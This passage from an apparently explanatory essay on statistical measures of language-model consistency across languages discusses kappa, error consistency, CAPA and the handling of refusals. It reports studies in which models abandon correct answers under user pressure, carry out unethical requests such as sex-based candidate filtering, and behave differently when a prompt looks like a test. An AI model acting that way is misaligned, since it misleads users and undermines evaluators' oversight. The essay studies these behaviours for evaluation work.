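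These models are also small and no longer recent. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a multilingual test with Spanish and Chinese, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of requests in every condition, so any gap between conditions was small. Mistral Small 4's refusal rate ranged from 73.7% to 88.4%.

### The ceiling on kappa

Llama refused every request in English, so its kappa would have been 0 however it had responded in Somali. This is the extreme case of a general limit. If two variants have different refusal rates, some answers have to differ, and raw agreement can be at most 1 minus the difference. Let p₁ be the higher refusal rate and p₂ the lower. The highest possible kappa is then

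maximum kappa = 2p₂(1 − p₁) / (p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁))

The maximum kappa is 1 when the two variants have equal refusal rates (other than 0 or 1), and 0 when only one of them always refuses or never refuses. A modest difference in rates can lower the maximum considerably if refusals are common. It is 0.80 for refusal rates of 55% and 45%, but 0.62 for rates of 90% and 80%.

*AfriSyCo* (Awuni, Gyening and Owusu, 2026) tested whether models abandon correct answers under pressure. The model first answered a multiple-choice question in one of six African languages. If the answer was right, a follow-up message named a wrong option and said it was correct. In Twi, a language spoken in Ghana, Qwen3-8B switched to the wrong option on 70.8% of 48 questions. With a paraphrased follow-up, it switched on only 4.2%.

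Those percentages correspond to 34 questions and 2. Even if we don't know which questions they were, these counts set limits on every measure. The two wordings had the same outcome on at most 16 questions, or 33%. Kappa must be between −0.09 and 0.04, which would suggest only that the two sets of answers were unrelated. Pi must be between −0.60 and −0.42. At least 32 questions changed in the same direction, and McNemar's test gives a probability below 1 in 10 million even in the least one-sided case, 34 changes against 2.

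Awuni and colleagues conclude that the wording of a prompt is part of what such a test measures. The result doesn't show whether the model is unusually unstable or the paraphrase put less pressure on it. Native speakers had reviewed the study's main prompts, but Awuni and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish that the prompts are equally forceful in every language. The example is also extreme. In a larger experiment with English follow-ups, they compared stating that the wrong option was correct with suggesting it. The firmer version increased switching with every phrasing, by 20, 29 or 43 points.

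*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* recommends reporting the maximum kappa and the bias index alongside kappa, to warn readers when kappa may not represent the data well. Dividing kappa by its maximum, however, would be a mistake. In the second invented test, the kappa of 0.31 is already the maximum, so the adjusted score would be a perfect 1 even though the model changed its answer to 40 of 100 requests.

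### When English is the only point of comparison

Multilingual evaluations often compare each language with English but not with the others. Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Lumen-bench*, a large test of what models do when they can use software tools. They wrote 108 plainly unethical workplace requests in Portuguese, had a model translate them into English, Spanish, Mandarin and Hindi, and counted how often 30 models carried them out. Nobody systematically checked the translations.

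Some gaps between languages were large. When instructed to refuse unethical requests, Llama-3.1-8B took harmful action on 1.2% of requests in English and 40.2% in Hindi. Across the panel, 14 models had a higher rate in Hindi than in English, 4 had a lower rate and 12 had the same rate. In Mandarin, 7 models had a higher rate than in English and 9 had a lower rate.

Bonás and colleagues tested only whether each language was worse than English, so their tests couldn't show that a language was safer. They also didn't test the largest difference between languages for the eight mid-priced models, which was the 4.7-point gap between Hindi and Mandarin. The rate of harmful action for these models was 5.7% in Hindi, 2.1% in English and 1.0% in Mandarin.

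Using English as the standard can also make the wrong behavior look normal. In an example from Bonás and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to show only male candidates for a job. It applied the filter in English, Portuguese, Mandarin and Hindi but refused in Spanish. Scoring by agreement with English would pass Portuguese, Mandarin and Hindi and fail only Spanish, where the model behaved properly.

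A model can also refuse harmful prompts more often in another language than in English. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports refusal rates for harmful prompts in English and several Indian languages. In a simulated deployment, Gemma-3-27B refused 71.9% in English and 93.0% in Kannada, while Qwen3-32B refused 80.9% in English and 63.8% in Kannada. An evaluator who checked only whether Gemma's English refusals also occurred in Kannada would miss the prompts it refused in Kannada but not in English, which make up at least 21% of the total.

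The same data show that a gap can depend on whether the prompt looks like a test. When the prompt was explicitly labeled as part of an evaluation, Qwen3-32B's refusal rate was 91.5% in English and 88.9% in Kannada, and the gap fell from 17.1 points to 2.6. Conversation length can also matter. *PowerBench* (2026) cites a study in which language had a significant effect on harmful output in longer conversations but not in single requests.

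Even complete comparisons with English don't show how two other languages compare with each other. Suppose a model refuses all of 100 harmful requests in English, 80 in Hindi and 80 in Tamil. The 20 requests it answers in Hindi may be the same 20 it answers in Tamil, or they may be entirely different. A user who can try all three languages would get answers to 20 requests in the first case and 40 in the second, although the comparisons with English are the same in both cases.

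Comparing all pairs becomes unwieldy as the number of languages grows. Five languages form 10 pairs, and the 61 languages in MUBENCH form 1,830, only 60 of which include English. For harmful requests, a simpler method is to record the languages in which the model refuses each one. The evaluator can then report the refusal rate for each language and the share of requests refused in all of them, and calculate the conditional rates for any pair that looks suspicious.

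## Separating consistency from accuracy and confidence

A model that answers every question correctly in every language must also be consistent. High accuracy also limits how often its answers can differ. If a model is right 95% of the time in both English and Spanish, its answers match on at least 90% of the questions. If it is right only 50% of the time in both, its answers might never match.

Kappa doesn't remove the agreement that comes from accuracy. Suppose a test has four options per question, with the right answers spread evenly over the letters, and a model's mistakes in one language are unrelated to its mistakes in the other. Kappa is then 0.04 at 40% accuracy and 0.54 at 80%, although the two sets of answers are related only through being correct more often than chance. Some researchers therefore subtract the agreement expected from accuracy. This changes the question from whether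 the answers stay the same to whether the model fails on the same items, and in the same way, more often than its accuracy implies.

### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced such a measure to find out whether people and image-recognition networks find the same pictures hard. They recorded only whether each answer was right or wrong and applied Cohen's kappa to those labels. If the two accuracies are a₁ and a₂, the terms of the usual formula are

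observed agreement = share of items on which both are right or both are wrong

expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

If both accuracies are 90%, for example, expected agreement is 0.82, and an observed agreement of 0.91 gives an error consistency of 0.5.

A difference in accuracy lowers the maximum score, just as a difference in refusal rates lowers the maximum kappa. If a model is right 90% of the time in English and 60% in Hindi, error consistency can't rise above 0.29. The score also has a lower limit, because observed agreement can't fall below |a₁ + a₂ − 1|. If both accuracies are 90%, the score can range from −0.11 to 1.

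Geirhos and colleagues also derived limits that depend only on expected agreement, e. When e is at least 0.5, the lowest possible score is (√(2e − 1) − e) / (1 − e) and the highest is 1. When e is below 0.5, the lowest is −e / (1 − e) and the highest is (1 − √(1 − 2e) − e) / (1 − e). These limits are looser than those based on both accuracies because different pairs of accuracies can produce the same e. In the English and Hindi example, e is 0.58. Two accuracies of 70% also give 0.58, and equal accuracies allow a score of 1. An evaluator who knows both accuracies should use the tighter limits.

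In one experiment, the pictures combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Pairs of people had an average error consistency of 0.33. ResNet-50, a standard network, scored only 0.07 with people but 0.71 with a network modeled on the primate visual system. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 vision models on recognizing objects from black silhouettes. Of these, 34 were more accurate than the human observers, but only four of the 34 matched the error consistency between people (0.49).

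Athreya and Malladi also rewrite the formula as twice the covariance between the two sets of right-or-wrong labels, divided by 1 minus expected agreement. Error consistency therefore measures whether the same items are hard for both. Kappa calculated on the answers themselves measures something different. The model in the earlier example refuses 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones under either wording, on a test with equal numbers of each. Kappa for its refusals is 0.81, because the model distinguishes the two kinds of request under both wordings. But if refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones counts as right, accuracy is 95% under each wording, and expected and observed agreement are both 0.905. Error consistency is then 0, because the model's errors under one wording don't predict its errors under the other.

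When accuracy is nearly perfect, error consistency depends on very few items, as kappa does when one answer dominates. If a model gets 98 of 100 questions right in each of two languages, its error consistency is 1 if it misses the same two questions in both, 0.49 if only one missed question is shared, and −0.02 if none is. The score therefore means little without a confidence interval.

Subtracting expected agreement doesn't make the score independent of accuracy, either. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the score and accuracy are uncorrelated when mistakes are unrelated, but can be correlated when mistakes are related. Across their four image sets, more accurate networks were more consistent with people on one set and less consistent on another, with no trend on the other two.

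### When two wrong answers differ

Error consistency counts two wrong answers as agreement even if the answers differ. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in two languages. It gets the same 40 right in both, and on each of the other 60 it gives a different wrong answer in each language. Its answers match on only 40% of the questions, but its error consistency is 1, the maximum. This can't happen when each question has two options, because only one of them is wrong.

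Any coefficient calculated on right-or-wrong labels counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested small models on competition-level mathematics in up to 55 languages. They treated each language as a rater that labels a problem "correct" or "incorrect" and calculated Fleiss' kappa. A high value means that the model solves the same problems in each language, but not that it gives the same wrong answers to the rest. Most of the problems have numerical answers, so many different wrong answers are possible. If the right answer is 45 and a model answers 12 in Korean and 700 in French, it counts as consistent on that problem.

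In one experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote several candidates for each step of a solution, and a larger model chose the best. More computation steadily raised average accuracy over 14 languages, but Fleiss' kappa showed no clear trend. Son and colleagues conclude that extra computation often reduces consistency across languages, which is a stronger claim than this result supports. The lack of a trend is still informative, because raw agreement might well have risen with accuracy.

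Fleiss' kappa pools accuracy across languages, whereas error consistency keeps each language's accuracy separate. As with pi and kappa for refusals, pooling is better for testing whether a model performs equally well in every language.

### CAPA term by term

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduced Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), a measure that distinguishes between wrong answers and also uses the models' probabilities. The researchers designed it to compare different models, in particular a grading model and the models it grades. Nine grading models gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

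CAPA applies to multiple-choice questions. To calculate *observed agreement*, the evaluator multiplies the two probabilities for each option, adds up the products and averages the sums over all questions:

observed agreement = average over questions of [sum over options of p₁(option) × p₂(option)]

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three options in English and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the same options in Swahili. Multiplying the two probabilities for each option and adding the products gives 0.42 + 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.49. This is how often the answers would match if the evaluator drew one at random from each set of probabilities. The evaluator can calculate this without knowing which option is correct.

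*Chance agreement* does require it. Let m₁ and m₂ be the average probabilities that the model puts on the right option in each language. Then

chance agreement = m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) × average of 1 / (number of options − 1)

CAPA calculates chance agreement by adding two probabilities: that two unrelated answers are both right, and that both are wrong but happen to be the same. The second assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options. For example, if there are four options and two models assign average probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 to the correct answer, the terms are 0.48 and 0.027, so chance agreement is about 0.51. CAPA then subtracts chance agreement from observed agreement and divides the result by one minus chance agreement. An observed agreement of 0.65 would therefore give a score of 0.29.

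An evaluator who has only the model's answers can assign a probability of 1 to each chosen option. With two options, this version is identical to error consistency. With more than two, it corrects the flaw described above. The model with 40 shared right answers and 60 differing wrong ones scores 0.17 instead of 1 on a four-option test. For more than two languages, Goel and colleagues average observed and chance agreement over all pairs before applying the formula.

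CAPA's chance term assumes an even spread over the wrong options because the letters have no fixed meaning when multiple-choice options can appear in any order. But a model can still favor a letter. Suppose it gives option A a probability of 90% on every question in every language and splits the rest evenly over B, C and D. If the right answers are evenly distributed, its average probability on the right option is 25%, and chance agreement is 0.25. Observed agreement between languages is 0.81, so CAPA is 0.75, even though the model's answers don't depend on the questions. A version of Cohen's kappa calculated from the same probabilities is 0, because its chance term includes the preference for A.

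CAPA also keeps the two accuracies separate. Goel and colleagues justify this choice with two pairs of models on a two-option test, each with an observed agreement of 0.5. They calculate a score of 0.26 for the pair with accuracies of 20% and 80%, and 0 for the pair with accuracies of 50% and 50%. (They write that the second pair is more similar, which contradicts these figures.) For two different models, it may be reasonable to score the same agreement higher when their accuracies differ. But if the pair is one model tested in English and in Amharic, the difference in accuracy is itself an inconsistency, and it raises the CAPA score in the same way that a one-way shift in refusals raises Cohen's kappa.

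### Twenty languages and eight models

Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *What if I ask in alia lingua?*, used CAPA to measure consistency across languages. They asked eight models the same 13,844 questions in each of 20 languages. The models came from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families and had 1 to 14 billion parameters. The questions came from GlobalMMLU, a translated test of general knowledge.

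Average CAPA across languages rose with both model size and accuracy (a correlation of 0.79 for each). Models were more consistent on science and mathematics than on the humanities. Different models answering in the same language agreed more when that language had more Wikipedia articles (a correlation of 0.92). Mishra and colleagues used the number of articles as a stand-in for the amount of text available.

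They also found that a model resembles itself in another language more than it resembles other models in the same language. They tested this with the Mann-Whitney U test, which compares every value in one group with every value in another and counts how often the value from the first group is larger. Dividing their counts by the number of comparisons gives the chance that a randomly chosen pair of languages within a model scores higher than a randomly chosen comparison with another model. A value of 50% would mean no difference.

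| Model | By CAPA | By Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 77% | 55% |
| Qwen3-4B | 69% | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B | 68% | 66% |
| Qwen3-14B | 72% | 72% |
| Gemma-3-1B | over 99% | 89% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 94% | 78% |
| Gemma-7B (older) | 91% | 69% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 86% |

All the values are above 50%, so the finding doesn't depend on CAPA, but CAPA makes the effect look much larger for several of the smaller models. One possible reason is that a model favors the same answer letter in every language. CAPA would count the resulting matches, while kappa would subtract them. The frequency of each letter in each language would show whether this happened.

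The significance tests are less reliable than the percentages. Twenty languages form 190 pairs, but the published counts and probabilities fit only if the calculation used 380, so each pair was counted twice. Counting each pair once would raise the published probability for Qwen3-1.7B under Cohen's kappa from 0.06 to about 0.10. The pairs also aren't independent, because they share languages and questions.

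An appendix illustrates CAPA with two raters who answer six questions with three possible labels. Both are right on the first five and choose different wrong labels on the sixth. Cohen's kappa is 0.71. Mishra and colleagues calculate a CAPA of 0.45 and attribute the lower value to the raters' high accuracy. But their chance agreement, 5/6 × 5/6 = 0.694, leaves out the chance that both raters choose the same wrong label. This shortcut comes from a variant for free-text answers, where two unrelated wrong answers almost never match. With three labels, they would match half the time, which adds 1/6 × 1/6 × 1/2 = 0.014 to chance agreement and lowers CAPA to 0.43. The difference is small here because mistakes are rare. Error consistency would be 1, because it ignores the difference between the two wrong labels.

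### How confidence enters the score

A measure of stability should give its highest score to a model that doesn't change at all, but CAPA can give such a model a low score. Suppose that on every question, a model gives three options probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 in both English and Spanish, and the first option is correct. Observed agreement is 0.25 + 0.2025 + 0.0025 = 0.455, and chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.375. CAPA is therefore (0.455 − 0.375) / 0.625, or about 0.13.

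Another example in the appendix by Mishra and colleagues shows the opposite case. Both sets of answers use the same three probabilities, but the second and third options swap theirs. The top answer is the same on every question, so Cohen's kappa is 1, while CAPA is −0.13. They take the negative score as a sign that CAPA detects conflicting second choices. It does, but with probabilities like these, even two identical sets would have scored only 0.13.

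Confidence can have a very large effect on CAPA. Suppose two models each get 60% of four-option questions right, and neither model's probabilities change across languages. The first always puts 97% on its top answer and 1% on each of the others, which gives a CAPA of 0.90. The second always puts 55% on its top answer and 15% on each of the others, which gives a CAPA of 0.13.

Goel and colleagues expected scores to stay below 1 and consider this a strength. They argue that two models that are nearly certain of the same answer agree more than two that each give it 80% probability, and that a measure based only on top answers misses this difference. They are right about sampled answers. If a user asks one of the less certain models the same question in two languages, the answers will often differ. But they would also differ if the user asked twice in English, so the low score is not evidence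 that the language matters.

They also argue that CAPA approaches 1 as the probability of the right answer approaches 1. They show that observed agreement approaches 1 but overlook that chance agreement does too. Suppose a model assigns 99% probability to the right option on every question in both languages and spreads the last 1% evenly over the other options. Observed and chance agreement are then equal, so CAPA is 0. If the model assigns 100%, CAPA is undefined. A confident model can score close to 1 only if it gets some questions wrong, and gets them wrong in the same way in both languages. This makes sense for finding shared mistakes, but as a general measure of consistency, CAPA gives no credit to the ideal model.

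An evaluator using the probabilities can also calculate observed agreement within each language by multiplying each set of probabilities by itself. In the first example, agreement is 0.455 within English, within Spanish and between the two, so the language made no difference. Agreement between two languages can never exceed the higher of the two within-language values, and the shortfall measures how much the language adds to the model's ordinary uncertainty.

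### Do the trends hold under other measures?

Larger models may well be more confident, and confidence alone could raise their CAPA. Mishra and colleagues write that all their results remain consistent under other measures, and they report results on the real data for two, Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi. Under both, consistency correlates with size at 0.89 and with accuracy at 0.97, each higher than under CAPA. The comparison between a model's own languages and other models also has the same direction as under CAPA, though it isn't statistically significant for Qwen3-1.7B under Cohen's kappa. The tables for these two measures don't cover the difference between science and the humanities.

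If kappa and pi used only the top answers, as in the paper's worked examples, these results make it unlikely that confidence explains the whole trend. But kappa and pi don't subtract the agreement expected from accuracy, and the example at the start of this section shows how strongly kappa can rise with accuracy alone. CAPA does adjust for accuracy, but confidence affects it. So the study shows that larger models give matching answers more often, but not that this agreement exceeds what their accuracy and confidence would produce. Calculating CAPA from top answers only, which the method already allows, would address both problems.

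Goel and colleagues likewise report that their main trends hold under alternative measures. Those trends concern similarity between different models, such as the finding that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so they don't show how a single model behaves across languages.

### Comparing methods at equal accuracy

Another approach avoids a chance formula. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) tested ways of helping models recall facts, such as having them translate a question into another language, answer it in that language and translate the answer back. Such methods made answers more accurate and more consistent across 13 languages. The researchers wanted to know whether consistency had improved only because accuracy had.

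Each pair of answers to the same question falls into one of three groups, or *strata*: both right, only one right, or both wrong. If a new method affects consistency only through accuracy, it should change the sizes of the groups but not how often answers match within each group. Its expected consistency is then the average of the old method's matching rates in the three groups, weighted by the new method's group sizes.

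Suppose that under the old method, two answers always match when both are right, never match when only one is right, and match 20% of the time when both are wrong. Under the new method, both answers are right in 60% of pairs, only one is right in 20%, and both are wrong in 20%. If the old match rates still held, consistency would be 0.60 + 0 + 0.04 = 64%. If the observed figure is 70%, accuracy doesn't explain the remaining 6 points.

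The table gives the results, in percent, for facts about roughly 2,000 sampled entities. A language model judged whether each answer was right and whether two answers matched.

| Old method → new method | Old | New | Expected from accuracy | Unexplained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer → reasoning in the question's language | 49.8 | 58.5 | 56.8 | 1.7 |
| Direct answer → reasoning in a language the model chooses | 49.8 | 70.8 | 66.4 | 4.3 |
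| Direct answer → reasoning in many languages | 49.8 | 74.1 | 68.1 | 6.0 |
| Reasoning in the question's language → in a chosen language | 58.5 | 70.8 | 67.8 | 2.9 |
| Reasoning in the question's language → in many languages | 58.5 | 74.1 | 69.6 | 4.5 |

In the third row, consistency rose by 24.3 points, and accuracy accounts for about three quarters of the increase. Diskind and colleagues also used the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test, which measures differences within each group and combines the results across groups, and a logistic regression that controlled for group. Both gave significant results for all five comparisons. In the regression, reasoning in many languages multiplied the odds of a match within a group by about 2.4. The tests may overstate the certainty, because each question contributes many pairs of languages.

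The grouping also shows where a gain in consistency that accuracy doesn't explain can come from. Two right answers to the same factual question should match, and a right answer shouldn't match a wrong one. Apart from judge errors and questions with several right answers, the gain can come only from pairs in which both answers are wrong. With a majority vote over the languages, the third row's new method was about 72% accurate, so both answers could be wrong in at most about 28% of pairs. To raise overall consistency by 6 points, the share of matching answers among those pairs would have to rise by at least 21 points. Most of the unexplained gain is therefore probably a tendency to repeat the same mistake in every language. This is plausible because the method sends each question through the same set of languages whichever language it came in, and a common mistake can win the vote every time.

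Consistency among wrong answers is also hard to compare across methods, because a more accurate method solves some questions that the old one got wrong, and the remaining questions may be of a different kind. If the model has a firm misconception about most of them, its wrong answers will match more often even if the new method did nothing else to make them consistent. The evaluator could check this by comparing the two methods only on questions that both got wrong.

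The stratified comparison has practical advantages over CAPA. It works with free text, doesn't need the model's probabilities and makes no assumption about how wrong answers are distributed. But it only compares two methods or two models on the same questions, so it can't score one model alone.

### Questions without an answer key

These corrections all require right answers, so they cannot be applied directly to most moral and political questions. Goel and colleagues observe that coefficients like Cohen's kappa come from surveys of people, which have no built-in notion of accuracy, and see this as a reason not to use them to compare models on knowledge tests. The same property makes these coefficients preferable for questions such as whether spousal love is conditional.

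Using a substitute answer key doesn't help. If the evaluator treats the model's English answers as correct, accuracy in English is 100%. Expected agreement with Swahili is then the share of Swahili answers that match the English ones, which is also the observed agreement, so the score is 0 however consistent the model is, or undefined if every answer matches. Using the model's most common answer across languages as the key has a similar defect, because "accuracy" would then measure consistency, and the correction would subtract what the evaluator wants to measure. Using a majority verdict from human readers avoids this circularity, but the score would then measure whether the model departs from popular opinion on the same dilemmas in each language, which is a different question.

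Harmful requests are an intermediate case. If a developer's policy specifies which requests the model should refuse, it can serve as the answer key. When the model should refuse every request in the test, a response is correct only if it is a refusal, so error consistency is identical to Cohen's kappa for refusals.

CAPA's observed agreement can be calculated without an answer key, and it can still be compared with agreement within each language. Suppose a model agrees with a political statement 95% of the time in English and 5% of the time in Arabic. Two answers in the same language would match about 90% of the time, but an English and an Arabic answer would match less than 10% of the time, so language clearly matters. If the model agreed 60% and 40% of the time instead, answers would match 52% of the time within a language and 48% across languages. The most likely answer would still flip,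 but most of the variation would occur without any change of language.

Moral questions also vary in something like difficulty. Nearly any model will answer that torturing someone for fun is wrong, and a test full of such questions will show high agreement for much the same reason that an easy knowledge test does. Where survey data exist, an evaluator could group the questions by how evenly people divide on them and compare models within each group. This would work like the stratified test but would not assume that the majority is right.

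## Refusals and unusable answers

Agreement coefficients require every answer to fall into a category, but language models sometimes refuse, hedge ("it depends on your values") or ignore the requested format. In *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025), where models filled in a questionnaire about learning habits, the share of missing answers ranged from 14% for GPT to 35% for LLaMa. By comparison, less than 1% of human responses were invalid in a survey experiment reported in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026). Evaluators have to decide how to handle unusable answers before calculating any score, and that decision can affect the result as much as the choice of coefficient.

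### Four treatments of the same answers

Suppose an evaluator asks a model ten yes-or-no questions in three languages. The answers below are invented, and a dash stands for anything other than yes or no.

| Question | English | Spanish | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 and 5 | no | no | no |
| 6 | yes | yes | no |
| 7 | yes | yes | – |
| 8 | no | no | – |
| 9 | yes | no | – |
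| 10 | – | – | – |

The evaluator can drop every item that has a dash, which leaves the first six questions. The answers then differ only on question 6, where one of the three pairs matches.

Dropping only the unusable answers keeps questions 7 to 9, with two answers each. In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, Krippendorff (2011) weights each question by its number of usable answers and ignores an answer if it is the only usable one for its question. With only two variants, dropping one answer would give the same observed agreement as dropping the whole question, because the remaining answer would have nothing to be compared with.

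The third option is to treat the dash as its own category, so question 10 counts as unanimous. The fourth is to treat each dash as different from every other answer, including other dashes, in which case question 10 counts as complete disagreement.

The table gives the results, with kappa calculated from pooled marginals as in Fleiss' version.

| Treatment | Questions left | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
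|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the item | 6 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Drop the answer | 9 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Make it a category | 10 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Treat each as unlike every other | 10 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.40 |

### Why the answer is missing

In an opinion survey, a refusal usually doesn't reveal which side the model would have taken, so treating it as missing data is reasonable. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) did this with simulated survey participants, excluding responses that matched none of the options.

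Simulations support dropping incomplete items when ratings are missing by accident. In *Kappa Coefficients for Missing Data*, De Raadt, Warrens and colleagues (2019) started with tables of 100 items rated by two people, deleted some ratings and tested how well three versions of kappa recovered the original value. When they deleted ratings at random, dropping the incomplete items gave almost exactly the right kappa on average, but treating "missing" as a category gave values that were far too low. For an original kappa of 0.80, the result was 0.14 too low with 5% of each rater's ratings missing and 0.51 too low with 30% missing. Dropping items still worked fairly well when only ratings in one category could go missing, with an error of at most about 0.06 in the two-category tables.

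In these simulations, however, a rating's chance of going missing never depended on whether the two raters would have agreed. A language model's refusals may well depend on something similar, because models tend to refuse contested questions. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compared models with participants in a European survey and excluded questions that at least one model refused completely. These included the two questions that people most often declined to answer, which asked where they stood politically between left and right and how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment.

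Suppose a model's answers would match across two languages on 95% of 80 easy questions and half of 20 contested ones, or 86% overall. If it refuses all the contested questions in one language, dropping them raises the measured agreement to 95%. Filling the gaps with estimates doesn't remove this problem, because it would assign the model opinions it never gave. However, in simulations with graded ratings, *Weighted Kappa for Interobserver Agreement and Missing Data* (Warrens, de Raadt and colleagues, 2025) found that borrowing ratings from similar items was less biased than deletion.

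Dropping every item that has an unusable answer also loses more data as the number of variants grows. If 5% of answers are unusable and they occur at random, a test in eight languages loses about a third of its items. Dropping only the unusable answers avoids most of that loss.

In a safety test, a refusal is the behavior under study, so it needs its own category. De Raadt and colleagues advise against making "missing" a category, but their advice applies when a true rating exists but is missing. When a model declines to help make a weapon, there is no such rating. If the dashes in the invented table are refusals, the model refused four questions in Swahili and one in each of the other languages. Dropping the incomplete items hid this difference from the evaluator.

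The fourth treatment suits answers that fail in every variant and have nothing in common, such as garbled text, but it is wrong for refusals. If a model refused 100 harmful requests, each asked in two wordings, treating each refusal as unique would give a raw agreement of 0 and a kappa of about −0.005, even though the model behaved the same way every time.

One test can produce several kinds of unusable answer. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, models trained only to predict text gave many more invalid answers than models trained to follow instructions. A few of the instruction-trained models' invalid answers were refusals, for example to make a hiring decision. It is better to record refusals, hedges and format errors separately, because an evaluator who labels them all "invalid" can't later choose a suitable treatment for each.

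It also helps to report two things separately, how consistently the model gives a usable answer and how consistent those answers are. In the invented table, raw agreement between the languages on whether there is a usable answer is 0.80, and kappa is 0.38. Among the usable answers, raw agreement is 0.83 and kappa is 0.66. The model is therefore less consistent about whether it answers than about the opinions it gives, which cannot be seen from any of the four earlier scores.

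### A coefficient for invalid answers

In *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026) built the fourth treatment into a coefficient. They wanted to know whether a model tailors its answers to the prompt's language even when it knows who the user is. For example, it might name Shakespeare when prompted in English and Cervantes when prompted in Spanish for the same British user.

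The test set uses everyday questions from a benchmark called BLEnD with any mention of a country removed, so that "What is the most popular sport in Mexico?" became "What is the most popular sport?" Most of the answer options belong to particular countries, such as football for Mexico and baseball for the United States. The set has 391 multiple-choice items based on 79 questions, each in English, Spanish, Chinese, Arabic, Indonesian, Korean, Greek and Persian. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 removed the country names and translated the options. In a check of 240 samples, about 2% still mentioned a country and 7% had translation problems, which could make a model look slightly less consistent than it is.

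Their coefficient, *Singleton Fleiss' kappa*, puts each invalid answer in a category of its own. Invalid answers therefore never match anything. Chance agreement is

chance agreement = sum over valid options of (share of all answers)² + e / (N × n)

where e is the share of invalid answers, N the number of items and n the number of languages. Resck and colleagues prove that the last term becomes negligible as the test grows. The coefficient then converges to a version of Fleiss' kappa that counts invalid answers as mismatches but gives them no categories. In the invented table, with only 30 answers, the two differ by 0.006. In a test with 3,128 answers, the difference is far too small to matter.

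Even on a very large test, Singleton Fleiss' kappa can differ from the kappa of the valid answers alone. Suppose a model would choose the same option for each question in every language, with the four options equally common overall, but a random 10% of its answers are invalid. Dropping those answers gives a kappa of 1, while Singleton Fleiss' kappa is about 0.76. Resck and colleagues intend this penalty because they think discarding errors makes models look too consistent. The score therefore measures how reliably a model follows the answer format as well as how consistent its answers are.

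### What consensus training changed

Resck and colleagues also trained three open models to be more consistent. For each training question, they took the model's most common answer across the eight languages, provided that the model gave it in at least two languages and no other answer was equally common. They then trained the model to prefer this answer in every language. The training also made one other answer less likely in each language. This was the model's original answer in that language if it was valid and differed from the most common one, and a randomly chosen alternative otherwise.

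The table shows the scores before and after training. The last column is the share of the eight languages in which the model gave its most common answer to an item, averaged over items.

| Model | Singleton Fleiss' kappa | Raw pairwise agreement | Unanimity rate | Share giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.31 → 0.41 | 0.48 → 0.55 | 0.09 → 0.15 | 0.65 → 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 → 0.48 | 0.56 → 0.62 | 0.18 → 0.25 | 0.71 → 0.74 |
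| Gemma-2-27B | 0.58 → 0.66 | 0.69 → 0.74 | 0.36 → 0.48 | 0.79 → 0.83 |

The scores imply that chance agreement stayed close to 0.25 in all three models, as expected when a model uses four options about equally. The gains therefore don't come from a growing preference for one answer letter. They are also larger than the statistical uncertainty of a single score (a standard deviation of about 0.03). Retraining the models with the same rule gave scores of 0.387, 0.505 and 0.669, so some of the differences between models may be due to luck in training.

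The correction for chance reversed one comparison. As an alternative to training, Resck and colleagues put sample questions with consistent answers in the prompt. For Llama, raw agreement was slightly higher with this method than after training (0.63 compared with 0.62), but kappa was lower (0.44 compared with 0.48). The prompted model's scores imply a chance agreement of 0.34, as expected if it chose one of the four letters about half the time.

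The rise in chance agreement is better evidence that the sample questions had this effect than the measure Resck and colleagues cite, the share giving the most common answer. That share can't show the effect because it is calculated separately for each item. A model that answered each item the same way in every language would have a share of 1 whether it always chose A or used all four letters equally.

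Llama also gave more invalid answers after training. The published error measure rose from 0.028 to 0.118. Its values for groups of languages suggest that it counts items with an invalid answer in at least one language, which would be about 11 items before training and 46 afterwards. The singleton treatment counts this side effect against the trained model, whereas dropping those items would have hidden it.

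The models also became more consistent in free text, but their scores were much lower. Gemma's rose from 0.24 to 0.28. Resck and colleagues matched free-text answers to lists of known answers and treated those they couldn't match as unique. At most 29% of answers could match any other answer under their strictest rule, compared with more than 90% under their most lenient. In free text, treating unmatched answers as unique therefore also penalizes answers that mean the same thing but that the rules don't match.

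### A model that always gives the same option

Kappa is undefined for a model that chooses the same option for every item in every language. Resck and colleagues set their coefficient to 0 in this case so that such a model doesn't look perfectly consistent.

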